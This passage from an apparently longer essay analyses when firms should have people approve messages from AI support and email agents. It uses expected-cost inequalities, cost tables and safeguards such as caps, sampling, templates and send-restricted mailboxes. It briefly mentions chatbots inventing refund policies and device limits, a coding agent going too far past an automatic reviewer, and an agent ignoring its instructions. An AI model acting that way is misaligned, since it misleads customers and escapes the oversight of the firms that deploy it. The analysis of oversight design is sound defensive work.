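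Zendesk is stricter and charges for an automated resolution only if the conversation stays inactive for 72 hours and an AI evaluation confirms that the agent dealt with the problem. Moffatt's conversation might have passed the first test, and would have failed the second only if the evaluator had checked the chatbot's answer against the airline's policy.

The percentages also depend on which conversations a company counts. Sher's *Update to Fin performance metrics* describes how Intercom stopped counting conversations in which Fin never had the chance to answer. In Sher's example, a firm has 1,000 conversations and Fin resolves 250. The change raises Fin's resolution rate from 33% to 50%, although Fin still resolves a quarter of all conversations. Intercom published its 67% average before making this change.

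Even so, approving every message is impractical at these volumes. If each of T-Mobile's 200,000 conversations contained four replies and each review took 33 seconds, the company would need more than 900 people working eight-hour shifts to approve the AI's replies. Callers would also wait half a minute in silence before every answer. Anthropic, whose models Intercom has used for Fin, advertises that Fin cut response times from 30 minutes to seconds, and waiting for approval would undo much of that gain.

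Intercom charges 99 cents for each resolution by its AI. At 28 cents per review, approving four replies would cost $1.12 in labour alone, more than Intercom's fee.

These savings must be weighed against the errors described earlier: Air Canada's false refund policy, Cursor's invented limit on devices, and BMW Toronto's excessive offer for a car. These cases show that such systems make expensive mistakes, but neither they nor the companies' resolution figures show how often. If each review costs $1, including delay, and catches 80% of errors, approving every reply would be worthwhile when more than one reply in 520 contained a $650 mistake, roughly the damages that Moffatt won. A firm that knows only its resolution rate can't tell whether its chatbot makes mistakes that often.

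Some firms already use graded approval. Intercom says that for billing problems, disputed transactions and subscription changes, Fin may gather the facts and take some steps, then pass the case to a person for confirmation. Customers might welcome that, since 84% of consumers in a Zendesk survey wanted a human option.

Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* announces a personal assistant that drafts email replies for the user to approve. Approving each draft makes sense for someone who sends a few emails a day and would be embarrassed by a bad one. Klarna presumably doesn't have a person approve each reply from its support assistant, because that would require many of the staff whose work the assistant took over.

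A supporter of blanket approval can accept all this by giving support chats a standing permission. The firm then has to decide deliberately to let its chatbot answer alone, and could allow answers about opening hours but not promises of refunds. But the blanket rule then no longer covers most of the messages such a firm sends.

### Deciding when to ask

A firm can compare the benefit of a review with its cost for one message at a time. It should review a message when

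*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Here *p* is the chance that the message is bad, *q* is the chance that the review catches it, *L* is the loss to everyone affected, and *c* is the cost of the review, including delay. This applies the earlier inequality, *p* × *d* × *H* > *c*, to a single message instead of the average draft and explicitly includes other people's losses.

The approach comes from decision theory. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied it to deciding when software should interrupt its user. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

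*Expected utility* is the average value of an action, weighted by the probability of each outcome. If *g* is the probability that the user wants the service, the expected utility of acting without asking is

*g* × (value of acting when the user wants it) + (1 − *g*) × (value of acting when the user doesn't).

LookOut could make the same calculation for asking and for doing nothing, then choose the option with the highest result. This typically produces two probability thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. Requiring approval for every message in effect sets the upper threshold at 100%, so the agent has to ask however likely the message is to be fine.

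The inequality gives a lower threshold for most messages. The agent should send a message without asking when the chance that it is fine exceeds 1 − *c* ÷ (*q* × *L*). With *c* at $1 and *q* at 0.8, the threshold is 93.75% for a message that could cost $20 and 99.975% for one that could cost $5,000. The second threshold is so close to certainty that a firm might as well review every such message.

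LookOut had an easier job than an email agent. If it guessed wrong, the user could correct or discard the appointment before saving it.

### A day with 200 messages

Suppose the furniture maker's agent writes 200 messages a day, in three groups. The figures are invented, and each review costs $1.

| Group | Messages | Chance of being bad | Loss if bad | Average loss per message | Loss prevented per review, if *q* is 0.8 |
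|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 150 | 1% | $20 | $0.20 | $0.16 |
| New contacts | 40 | 3% | $200 | $6 | $4.80 |
| Sensitive | 10 | 5% | $5,000 | $250 | $200 |

Reviewing a routine message costs $1 and saves 16 cents. Even a perfect reviewer would save only 20 cents. The other two groups are worth reviewing, so graded approval would hold 50 messages a day for review and send the other 150 without it.

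| Policy | Chance of catching a bad message | Loss prevented | Cost of review | Net benefit per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 200 | 0.8 | $2,216 | $200 | $2,016 |
| Review new contacts and sensitive messages | 0.8 | $2,192 | $50 | $2,142 |
| Review all 200, with a tired reviewer | 0.4 | $1,108 | $200 | $908 |

If the reviewer stays alert, graded approval is better by only $126 a day, so the labour spent on routine mail is a fairly weak argument against the blanket rule. Approval fatigue matters much more, though the evidence for it is suggestive, not conclusive. When the reviewer reads everything, each percentage point of lost attention costs the firm $27.70 a day, because it affects the sensitive messages too. A drop in attention from 80% to 75% would cost more than the $126 a day that graded approval saves.

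### What happens when the grading is wrong

The calculation so far assumes that software puts every message in the right group. A supporter of blanket approval would object that this assumes away premise 3, and the objection is serious. If the software grades a sensitive message as routine, nobody reviews it. The firm saves $1 and loses $200 of protection, for a net loss of $199.

Without fatigue, graded approval loses its $126 advantage once the software misgrades more than 0.63 of the ten sensitive messages a day, or about 6%. With fatigue, the advantage is $1,234, and the software would have to misgrade 62% of the sensitive messages before the blanket rule did better.

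Anthropic's automatic reviewer missed 17% of the real cases in which a coding agent had gone too far. Emails are different, but if the furniture maker's software misgraded 17% of its sensitive messages, graded approval would net about $1,804 a day. Reviewing all 200 messages would then be the better choice only if the firm's reviewer still caught at least 72% of the bad ones.

The firm can also tell the software to hold any doubtful message for review. Reviewing a routine message unnecessarily costs 84 cents and missing a sensitive one costs $199, so the firm can hold over 200 routine messages to catch one sensitive message and still come out ahead. That is more routine mail than the agent writes in a day. On these figures, the reviewer's limited attention is the only reason not to go back to reviewing every message.

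### Rare disasters and other people's losses

Average losses may not reflect a rare disaster. Suppose a routine email occasionally goes out with the customer list attached and causes a $50,000 loss. If the reviewer is alert, reviewing all routine mail is worth the cost when this happens more than once in about 48,000 messages, or roughly once every ten months at 150 messages a day. A firm that has used its agent for half a year without such an accident therefore can't conclude that its routine mail is safe enough to send without review.

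If the reviewer is tired, the accident would have to happen about once every 16 days before blanket approval beat graded approval. Software that held every email with an attachment would prevent this accident more cheaply than either kind of approval. Blanket approval is more valuable against accidents that nobody thought to write a rule for.

The calculation also treats a $50,000 loss as 50,000 times as bad as a $1 loss. A $50,000 loss is worse than that for a small firm that couldn't survive it, so such a firm has reason to review more messages than the averages alone would justify.

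Counting losses to outsiders can also change whether an individual message is worth reviewing. Suppose the agent gives a customer the wrong time for a meeting. The firm loses $20 in goodwill, and the customer loses $150 in wages and petrol. With *L* at $170, a review prevents an average loss of $1.36, which is more than the $1 it costs. But the firm saves only 16 cents of its own money, so it has no financial reason to do the review. A court can change this by making the firm pay for the customer's loss, as the tribunal did in Moffatt's case.

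Reviewing has costs for outsiders as well. If waiting for approval cost the customer another $1 in this example, *c* would be $2 and the review would no longer be worthwhile.

### Caps, samples and templates

A firm that leaves its routine mail unread before sending can still protect itself in cheaper ways.

A volume cap limits how many messages an agent can send in a given time. It costs almost nothing and restricts the damage from an agent that repeats a mistake, but the firm has to set it to suit its normal traffic. The daily cap of 200 that Nylas suggests as a starting point equals this agent's ordinary output, so it would block legitimate mail on a busy day. A separate cap of 60 new contacts a day would leave room for the usual 40 and stop a mass mailing early. Nylas also recommends attaching a unique key to each send request so that a retry after a network failure doesn't send the email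 twice, though the key wouldn't stop an agent that writes the same order again.

Sampling means that a person reads some messages after they have gone out, so it doesn't delay them as approval does. Suppose the owner reads 15 of the day's 150 routine emails each evening and notices 80% of the errors in them. If an update causes the agent to quote the wrong delivery time in one routine email out of ten, the owner has about a 71% chance of noticing on the first day and 92% by the second. The firm can then send corrections. But the sample would very likely miss a single leaked customer list, and the firm couldn't undo the leak even if the owner found it.

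A sample can also show whether the software grades messages correctly. If it misgrades 6% of sensitive messages, which is the break-even point without fatigue, the owner should find about two a month in the sample. Finding many more would be a reason to hold more messages for approval.

The guide *How do I build a human-in-the-loop workflow?* from AgentMail, a company that provides mailboxes for agents, suggests copying a person on every email. That removes the delay of waiting for approval, but a manager who receives 200 copies a day will probably stop reading them.

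An approved template works like the fixed order form. A person checks the wording once, and software fills in the blanks from the firm's records. If 100 of the 150 routine messages can use templates, and this cuts their error rate from 1% to 0.2%, the firm avoids $16 of losses a day. An hour of the owner's time spent writing the templates would then pay for itself in two days. But any mistake in a template's wording goes to everyone who gets that message.

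| Error | Volume cap | Sampling after sending | Approved template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sends the same order over and over | Limits the number | May find it that evening | Doesn't help |
| Agent often quotes the wrong delivery time | Doesn't help | Probably finds it within two days | Prevents it if the firm's records are right |
| Agent attaches the customer list once | Doesn't help | Probably misses it | Prevents it if the template allows no attachments |
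| Agent thanks 300 strangers | Limits the number | Finds it after some have gone | Prevents it if strangers can receive only approved templates |

These measures work for routine mail because most mistakes there are small, repeated or easy to correct. They are poor substitutes for approving the ten sensitive messages, where one mistake costs $5,000.

AgentMail describes using two mailboxes to separate mail that needs approval from mail that doesn't. The agent can send to known recipients from one, but can only write drafts in the other. The second mailbox's credential doesn't permit sending, so the agent can't skip approval there even if it ignores its instructions. AgentMail recommends starting a new agent with drafts and copies to a person, then letting it send routine mail alone once it has earned some trust.
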